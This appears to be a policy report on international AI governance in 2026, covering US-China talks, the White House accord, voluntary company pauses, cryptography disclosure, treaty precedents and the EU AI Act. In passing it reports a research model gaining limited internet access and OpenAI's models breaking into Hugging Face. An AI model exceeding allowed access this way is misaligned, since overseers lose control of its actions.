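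These accounts are consistent, but they allow very different practices. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that someone switched the system on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their official summaries. That commitment was narrower and also lacked inspections, but each side could later quote the other's summary.

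### Six companies and the White House

Four days after Xi's visit, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page text, each company should build internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and check that its models behave as intended, put a dedicated team in charge of the controls, have an outside auditor verify them, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices.

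Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

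| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

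These promises are unusually easy to check, since it will be clear by New Year whether each company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies set the standards themselves. An auditor hired by the company it audits also has a conflict of interest. Accountants manage this conflict through licences, common rules and legal liability, but AI auditing has few of these so far.

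The accord also covers only the companies that signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, and no Chinese developer took part. Citizens and legislators had little part in it. Some had already complained about a related arrangement, the confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier systems. On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish that framework. If Americans cannot read the terms of such a review, people in other countries, who will use the same models, have even less chance of influencing those terms.

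### Companies that stopped on their own

Several frontier developers slowed down in 2026 without any agreement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend.

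Anthropic went further in November. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

These decisions changed frontier developers' behavior more clearly than any text signed by governments has. They involved no negotiation and took effect at once. But each company chose when to stop and when to start again, and outsiders mostly had to trust its account of both. The effect on the race as a whole may also be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This roughly matches Gan's model, in which a lab that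 slows down alone gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

A joint pause would do more, but in the United States it might break the law. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse service for customers. A company that holds back on its own does not break this rule. On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks on safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

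The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, because several executives can favour the same policy in public without having agreed to carry it out. The suit still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting their rivals. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use a safety exemption to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals. But without guidance, the pauses that carry the least legal risk are those each company makes alone, and these do the least to slow the race.

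### Who may know about weaknesses in encryption

At the end of November 2026, a handful of companies and agencies had to decide what to let the rest of the world know about the security of its communications. They handled two sets of discoveries differently.

Anthropic published the first set of papers on 30 November. An internal Claude model had found new results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One of the four papers describes a new attack. Because the work was public, outsiders could check what the attack could break. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards. It advised governments and companies to keep moving to the new codes.

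The second set of findings, which remains unpublished, concerns cryptography already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses they had found, and officials then urged a faster switch to newer codes. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials and the companies still maintain that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announces no pause, but says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop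 their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The case for withholding the details is strong. An attacker could use a published method the same day, while banks, hospitals and phone makers need years to replace their encryption. Nobody outside a small circle needs to know the method to start replacing it. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software maker in private and publish only after a fix is available.

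But they do need to know how urgent the replacement is. A central bank in Kenya or Brazil has to set its budget based on a warning from Washington that it cannot examine. Its government also has no say over who sees the findings in the meantime, and the agency asking to control them has an interest in reading foreign messages. The agency may be acting in good faith, but other countries have reason to want someone else to examine the evidence too.

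Secrecy of this kind has worked before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, now known as differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the agency's request. Academics published the method only around 1990. Secrecy may not last another fifteen years this time, because open-weight models trail the best public models by months. The companies' internal models are further ahead, but rivals elsewhere will probably be able to look for the same weaknesses well before every old system is out of use.

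The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar objection to slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Defenders who stop looking for weaknesses would then learn of the next one from an attacker. Her argument is weaker where no repair is available, because more research then produces attacks faster than defences. For encryption, though, replacements exist, and more testing by cryptographers makes them safer to adopt.

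A small group handled the first hours of this case better than a universal forum could have, because an unpatched weakness should not be debated by 193 delegations. The problem is that the same few actors then also decide how long to keep the weakness secret and which governments to tell.

### Were small groups faster, and did they go deeper?

Small groups often produced texts faster than broader ones. The G7 needed five months for its code, and the six companies had dates for their promises nine weeks after signing the accord, while UN members took 22 months from agreeing on a scientific panel to reading its first report. But any group can write a short voluntary text quickly. The institute network published its guide to automated evaluation 20 months after its founding, although its members had run joint tests in the meantime. The Council of Europe began its negotiations in 2022, and four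 years later its convention still seemed to need more ratifications.

There is less evidence that small groups agreed to stronger duties. The smallest group, the United States and China, committed only to talks. The largest, the 57 states and the EU that negotiated at the Council of Europe, produced the only binding duties, though with exemptions for much of what matters in frontier AI.

American policy explains this pattern better than the number of members does. The same administration opposed the UN panel, limited the dialogue with China and preferred voluntary promises at home. Its predecessor signed the convention, but only after securing the option to leave companies out. A country with most of the world's frontier developers can keep an agreement from requiring much, whether it negotiates with one other government or with 192. The table compares the main small groups with the UN Dialogue.

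| Arrangement | Who attends | Who influences the text | What members must do | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code and OECD reports | G7 and partner countries; 25 organisations had reported by May 2026 | G7 governments, with experts from their countries | Nothing; reporting is voluntary | Several publish accounts of their safety practices |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | The institutes, with a strong American role | Nothing binding | Indirect, through better tests |
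| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, including the EU | 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries | Protect human rights, once in force and with exemptions | Little, since most training is exempt |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | The same two | Hold talks and set up an incident channel | None so far |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | The companies and the White House | Keep voluntary promises on audits, controls and board reviews | Outside auditors, if the companies meet their deadlines |
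| UN Dialogue | All 193 UN members may; at least 163 did | Two co-chairs, after consultations | Nothing | None so far |

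## Can institutions be designed so that inclusion costs less?

Extra members slow or weaken an agreement mainly when all of them must accept a common rule and any of them can block it. Governments can design institutions to avoid that situation, and most proposals for AI draw on existing arrangements for air travel, the ozone layer, money laundering and company tax. Some designs give countries outside the leading group a vote, while others offer only a seat or a share of the benefits.

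### Dividing the work

Klein and Patrick (2024) argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that AI raises too many different problems for one institution. They identify four tasks: building scientific knowledge, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. A universal body could handle the science and the broad norms, where one more member causes little delay. Smaller groups with the right skills could test models, verify that countries keep their promises and respond to incidents.

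Much of this division already exists. The UN has its scientific panel, ten institutes compare their tests, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But these bodies have few connections. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory disrupted hospitals in Peru and Ghana, China could use the channel to warn the United States, but nobody would have to warn Peru or Ghana. The UN panel also cannot make any institute test for a danger it describes.

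The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer connects science and decisions more firmly. Its members must review their limits on harmful chemicals at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. A similar rule for AI could require the testing institutes to respond publicly to each risk the UN panel identifies. Without a link of this kind, only a few countries would make the decisions about AI, even if most took part in the discussions.

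### Starting small and letting others in

A few major players could also begin alone. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that even a very partial consensus on minimum standards would be enough to start. Any other state could join once it met published conditions, such as having a regulator with the power to stop a training run. Publishing the conditions makes it harder for the founders to favor friends over rivals. The option of starting small may also help broader talks, because a government that blocks a universal agreement knows that the others can go ahead without it.

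In international tax, many countries joined an agreement after others had set its terms. In 2015 the OECD and G20 countries agreed on a package of measures against tax avoidance by multinational companies, and in June 2016 they opened the work to other countries through the Inclusive Framework. It began with 89 members and had 140 by 2021, all formally on an equal footing, according to the OECD (2021). But Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, objects that countries had to accept the existing package to join and could not influence the mandate for the negotiations that followed.

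Developing countries' influence has grown much less than their numbers. Officials from poorer countries have won some narrow but significant changes, usually where they had technical expertise and good contacts. Many governments have nobody to send to the working groups where such changes happen.

A country that joined an AI agreement in 2030 could likewise find that the founders had already chosen the tests and thresholds. The founders could set an expiry date for the first rules and give later members a full vote on what replaces them. Those members could then vote to weaken the rules, so the founders might insist that only a large majority can lower the minimum requirements.

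### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to make such a group grow. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them, and certify the countries that passed. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

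National regulators would do most of the inspecting. In one version of the plan, they would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest covering models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The two limits are consistent, since 1,000 H100s would need about a month to perform that many calculations. But GPT-6 Astra was trained with more than 900 times as many, so the training limit, chosen in 2023, would now cover many models far behind the frontier. Under the proposal, regulators would adjust this limit, and they would have to do so often.

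This design makes inclusion less risky and less burdensome. Inspectors from rival states don't enter a developer's laboratories, so admitting more countries doesn't expose the developer's secrets. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf instead of building its own agency. The governing board could reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and others for countries without frontier developers.

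The closest model is aviation. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has run compulsory audits of how well governments oversee their airlines and airports. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but countries with large aviation markets act on its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992 and can restrict airlines from countries that fall short. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

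Countries that fail can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and puts pressure even on countries that never joined it. It examines both a country's laws and how well they work in practice, and it publishes a "black" list and a "grey" list of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by October 2006 it had removed all of them after they changed their laws or practices. This is good evidence that exclusion can change what governments do, though it does not show how much money laundering fell.

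An equivalent for AI would be harder to enforce. A foreign aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it, but a model arrives over the internet. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are easier to stop at a border, so a ban on selling them to uncertified countries would probably work better than a ban on imports. The chip ban would also affect the many countries that export no AI and would lose little from an import ban.

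The founding group also has to be large enough that exclusion costs a country more than proper regulation would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper regulation would cost a country $1 billion a year and that its AI companies earn $3 billion a year abroad. If certified countries account for a fifth of those earnings, exclusion costs the country $600 million a year, so it stays out. If they account for half, exclusion costs $1.5 billion, so it joins.

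Trager and colleagues would strengthen the pressure by certifying only countries that impose the trade restrictions, so a government that spared an ally would risk its own certificate. They concede that if a key market left, other countries might leave too. The hardest case for AI is the United States. If Kenya failed its assessment, other countries would lose little by excluding its AI products, but excluding American ones would cut them off from most of the leading models.

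### Paying countries to join

The Montreal Protocol combined a threat with an offer. From 1990, members banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, though non-members that showed they kept to the limits could be exempt. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments agreed on a fund to help pay for replacing the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had made such help a condition of joining. This fits the broader finding that treaties offering assistance attract more members, and it is stronger evidence than the statistics because both governments had stated that condition.

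The fund still supports newer commitments. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty's restrictions to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the fund had approved plans in 91 developing countries and that almost all parties had met their first targets.

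But donors can become less generous. In 2023 they agreed on almost $1 billion for three years, the largest amount ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. For 2027 to 2029 they agreed on $695 million, although experts had estimated a need of at least $1.2 billion. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The rest is left over from earlier years, so slow spending explains part of the drop.

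For AI, a country could receive access to models, time on shared computers, or training for engineers and regulators in return for tracking its advanced chips and reporting accidents. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that such deals would reduce inequality between countries, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security, private companies own most of the technology, and many poorer countries lack the infrastructure to use it. They also fear that sharing will become another way for the United States and China to compete for allies, and that the countries receiving help will become more dependent.

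That danger depends on the kind of help. A refrigerator factory that has switched to safer chemicals keeps its new equipment whatever the donors do, but a company can withdraw access to its AI model overnight. Chips inside the country, trained staff and models that run on local machines make the recipient more independent, though the chips and local models also make it harder for the donor to prevent misuse.

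The offer also competes with Chinese open-weight models, so access to a closed American model is a weaker reward than money for new equipment was in 1990. Computing power and training may be more attractive, since free models provide neither.

### Letting regional blocs speak for their members

A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow several negotiations at once. If the 55 members of the African Union pooled their specialists, one team could attend every important meeting, and other negotiators would have to take its position seriously. ASEAN, the association of eleven Southeast Asian states, could do the same on a smaller scale.

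The African Union and ASEAN have developed their own approaches. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024 by the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. It found that all four prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and gender equality. The African Union stressed control over its own data, while ASEAN dealt with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power would dominate.

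A bloc can bargain well only if its members have agreed on a position and will carry out what it promises. EU members have given the EU authority to negotiate trade agreements for them. African states have given the African Union no comparable power over AI. ASEAN decides by consensus, so one reluctant member can keep the rest from agreeing on a position before the wider talks begin. Three of its members, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei, have signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while Singapore belongs to the institutes' network with the United States and Britain.

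Small states, which have little influence at the UN, may also have little inside their own bloc, where larger members such as Nigeria or Indonesia count for more. Joint teams of experts would ease the staff shortage without requiring any state to give up its vote, and are probably the more realistic first step.

### Accepting different rules that protect people equally well

Countries can cooperate without copying each other's laws if each accepts that the other's rules serve the same function. One might require an outside audit before a company releases a model, and another might require a licence and make the company pay for any harm. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence. Their example is bias in AI systems, where APEC favours supervised trials of new products, ASEAN asks for fairness safeguards when companies put a system into use, and the African Union wants data that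 represents African populations. They conclude that the outcomes of these approaches converge.

Their evidence does not go that far, because official documents show what governments intend, not whether fewer people suffer discrimination. Equivalence may be difficult to establish even when comparing written rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Two countries may therefore have equally strict rules that apply to different models.

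The global minimum tax is a recent example of governments accepting different rules. In 2021 most members of the Inclusive Framework agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax in each country where they operate. If a country charges 5% on €100 million of profit, other countries can, roughly speaking, collect the missing €10 million. The low-tax country then gains little by staying out and may as well collect the money itself.

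The United States objected to other countries collecting this tax from American companies, and Congress considered a "revenge tax" in response. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies in exchange for its removal, as Transport Topics reports. In January 2026 all 147 members of the Inclusive Framework accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement, under which companies from countries with an eligible tax system are exempt from parts of the minimum tax. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* describes how members decide which systems qualify. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* announces an evidence-based review to keep competition fair.

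Campaigners Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The G7 settled the exemption first and the other members adopted it afterwards. Power did more than any comparison of results to decide what counted as equivalent. The same could happen with AI if Washington demanded that other governments treat US companies' voluntary audits as equal to binding law.

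Common tests would make that harder. Each country could regulate in its own way as long as its developers' models passed the same tests. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence by certifying AI and mediating between the two leading powers, which cannot easily check each other's claims. The paper compares this with medicine, where regulators rely on trials and later monitoring even when nobody fully understands how a drug works. But both powers would have to trust the certifier, and a country that buys its chips from one of them would find that trust hard to earn.

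### What the older agreements had that AI lacks

All four precedents grew considerably, but they gave later members very different amounts of influence.

| Arrangement | Growth | What outsiders risk | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 29 states and the European Community in 1989; 198 parties in 2026 | Losing trade in the restricted chemicals | All parties; a vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrialised countries voting |
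| Aviation audits | 52 states signed ICAO's founding treaty in 1944; 193 members now | Losing access to large markets | A council elected by all members sets the standards; each market decides on its own restrictions |
| FATF | 16 members in 1989; 40 at the end of 2023 | Suspicion from foreign banks | FATF members; most other countries have a say only through regional bodies |
| Minimum tax | 89 members of the Inclusive Framework in 2016; 147 in 2026 | Other countries collecting the missing tax | Formally all members; the G7 settled the American exemption first |

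The Montreal Protocol gave latecomers the most power of the four and is also the most successful. Its parties have ended the use of more than 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and they have nearly always decided by consensus. When two countries competed for a committee seat in July 2026, the chair of a preparatory meeting warned that this could lead to the first vote in the treaty's 40 years. The treaty has been effective while sharing power, but it was helped by several conditions that AI governance mostly lacks.

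Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-depleting products they had to give up. A frontier AI developer may have no substitute to sell, because the skills that help a model find software flaws for defenders also make it useful to attackers. The United States and other leading governments wanted strong limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas Washington now rejects global governance of AI. Tran adds that AI is harder to see inside, spreads more easily and changes faster.

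Outsiders can also check compliance with the ozone treaty by measuring the air. Scientists have found more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties responded only by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis, but they at least knew that something was wrong. Outsiders can't detect a secret AI training run this way. The nearest substitute is records of chip sales and electricity use, from which outsiders can learn little about what a model can do.

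AI is easier to control than money laundering in one respect. Money laundering can happen in any bank, but frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips, nearly all of which are packaged in Taiwan. If the United States, Taiwan and the main equipment makers joined an agreement, its members could therefore offer or withhold chips that almost every developer needs. This advantage is greatest for new frontier models and disappears once somebody publishes a model's parameters.

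### One central body or many overlapping ones?

Most of these designs would add another institution to a field that already has several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade and environmental agreements to compare a single global body with a collection of overlapping ones.

A central body has more authority and can stop institutions from working against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs because they spare the ozone layer, even though HFCs are greenhouse gases, which climate agreements were trying to reduce. Governments resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, similarly argues that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance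 because fragmented rules cannot contain risks that cross borders.

Centralisation would also help small delegations. In 2026, a government that wanted to follow the main talks needed people in New Delhi in February, Geneva and Shanghai in July, and New York in September. The United States can send a different team to each, but small countries and civil society groups have to choose, and may miss the meeting where others settle the wording.

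Having many bodies also makes forum shopping easier, which means moving an issue to the institution where the desired outcome is most likely. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted dealing with it at the UN's trade and development agency, where developing countries were pressing their case, and moved it first to a specialised agency and then to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful cases of forum shopping. But weaker actors can do it too. When talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments took the issue elsewhere and secured the 1997 ban.

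The case against a central body is that it could be slow and do lasting harm if it failed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Still, AI models change a great deal in 91 months. A central body would also give lobbyists a single target, and governments might keep it even if it worked badly, rather than build something better. Cihon and colleagues consider a badly designed central institution worse than fragmentation.

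They also warn that centralisation may solve the wrong problem, since the main obstacle could be rivalry between powerful states. The events of 2026 support this warning. Given American opposition to the UN panel, a new central regulator would probably start without the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, and would have little effect on how those companies train their models.

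Governments can reduce the burden on small delegations without waiting for that to change. They could hold related meetings in the same city and week, let people take part online, and accept one incident report for several bodies. But savings can exclude people. At their November meeting, the Montreal Protocol's parties agreed to shorten one set of talks by a day and to hold their steering committee's meetings only in English. The second measure puts delegates who work in French or Arabic at a considerable disadvantage to those who work in English.

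## Can the European Union set AI rules for the rest of the world?

The European Union can sometimes change what companies do abroad through regulatory leadership, without negotiating with other governments or giving them a vote. A company must follow EU rules to sell to Europeans, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that Europe had gained great power over world markets this way, without needing international institutions.

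### How European rules spread

Lawyers call it a de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to apply EU rules outside Europe, and a de jure effect when foreign governments write similar rules into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because a firm that already meets EU standards may lobby its own government to impose them on local rivals. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread in both ways.

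Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the effect, all of which must hold:

- The market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- Regulators have the staff, expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- Politicians are willing to make the rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Investors can send their money elsewhere, but companies cannot relocate Europe's consumers.
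- Varying the product from market to market is difficult or expensive.

The last condition explains why companies follow some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. Sometimes companies have no legal choice, since two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. In other cases the technology is hard to separate by region, or making one version for everybody is cheaper. Some companies also worry that giving Brazilian customers, for example, less protection than Europeans would hurt their reputation.

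In a hypothetical case, a safety rule would cost a developer €50 million a year in lost sales outside Europe, while training and testing a second model without the safeguard would cost €200 million. The developer would then sell the European version everywhere. But if the rule only required a report to European regulators, the developer could withhold that report from other regulators at almost no cost. Much of the argument about the AI Act is over which of these cases it resembles.

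### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan, are legal but carry strict obligations. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other systems face no new obligations.

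The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament and the member states added to the Commission's original proposal. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and training GPT-6 Astra took more than 90 times that many.

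The EU is phasing in these rules over three and a half years. The dates below come mostly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The date for older models comes from Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, but no enforcement yet |
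| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for newer models; rules on chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| August 2027 | Enforcement for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

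The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them in mid-2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this problem.

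The postponement changed nothing for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, require access to it and order the provider to correct it or take it off the market, according to Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, found the questions less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

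*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to see the process through, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves.

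### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states the duties on general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models. Companies that sign can prove they comply with the Act by following the code, while those that refuse are still bound by the Act and must prove compliance another way.

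Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. None of the big companies that Euronews named had left, and the list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list, not even Moonshot or Z.ai, which make the two leading open-weight models.

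### Do the five conditions hold for AI?

The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, who use generative AI slightly more than Americans do, so its market is large enough to matter. The American signatures on the voluntary code fit that explanation, though signing is a small concession in return for easier dealings with a regulator. The market gives the EU less influence over a developer that gives its model away. If a Chinese company earns almost nothing in Europe, a fine of 3% of its turnover may be hard to collect, and Europeans can still download the model's parameters.

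The EU is weakest on regulatory capacity. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff in July. National governments must enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

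The EU's AI rules are strict by international standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no binding duty to evaluate models in any of the nineteen jurisdictions it examined outside the EU. It is less certain that the EU will enforce its rules firmly. The same paper quotes Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile because technology rules now attract far more attention and American opposition than before.

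Bradford expects the stricter regulator to prevail, which makes sense if a product that satisfies the stricter law automatically satisfies the others. But California's 2025 law on frontier models has different requirements from European law, so a developer that follows the European rules perfectly still has to do separate work for California. The California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and organises its duties by two categories, catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, which have no exact equivalent in European law.

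The Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, so developers cannot avoid it by moving their training runs elsewhere, and they cannot move their European customers. The fourth condition therefore holds for companies that sell access to models, but not for those whose models spread as free downloads.

Researchers disagree most about the fifth condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises Christoph's argument that companies can split AI compliance by country more easily than privacy compliance. To comply with the GDPR, they rebuilt their systems for storing and handling data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, they can use the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that adapting the model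 for each market would be so expensive that the code becomes a worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Both are probably right about different parts of the code. A company can easily produce model documentation or a copyright policy for Europe alone. But if it trains a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, it has little reason to train another that will help. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

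Even there, the EU cannot take all the credit. Several leading developers had made voluntary safety promises at the Seoul summit more than a year before the code appeared. The AI Act turned promises like these into legal duties backed by fines. Outsiders still can't easily tell how much additional testing the companies do because of the Act, in Europe or elsewhere.

### What companies say they follow

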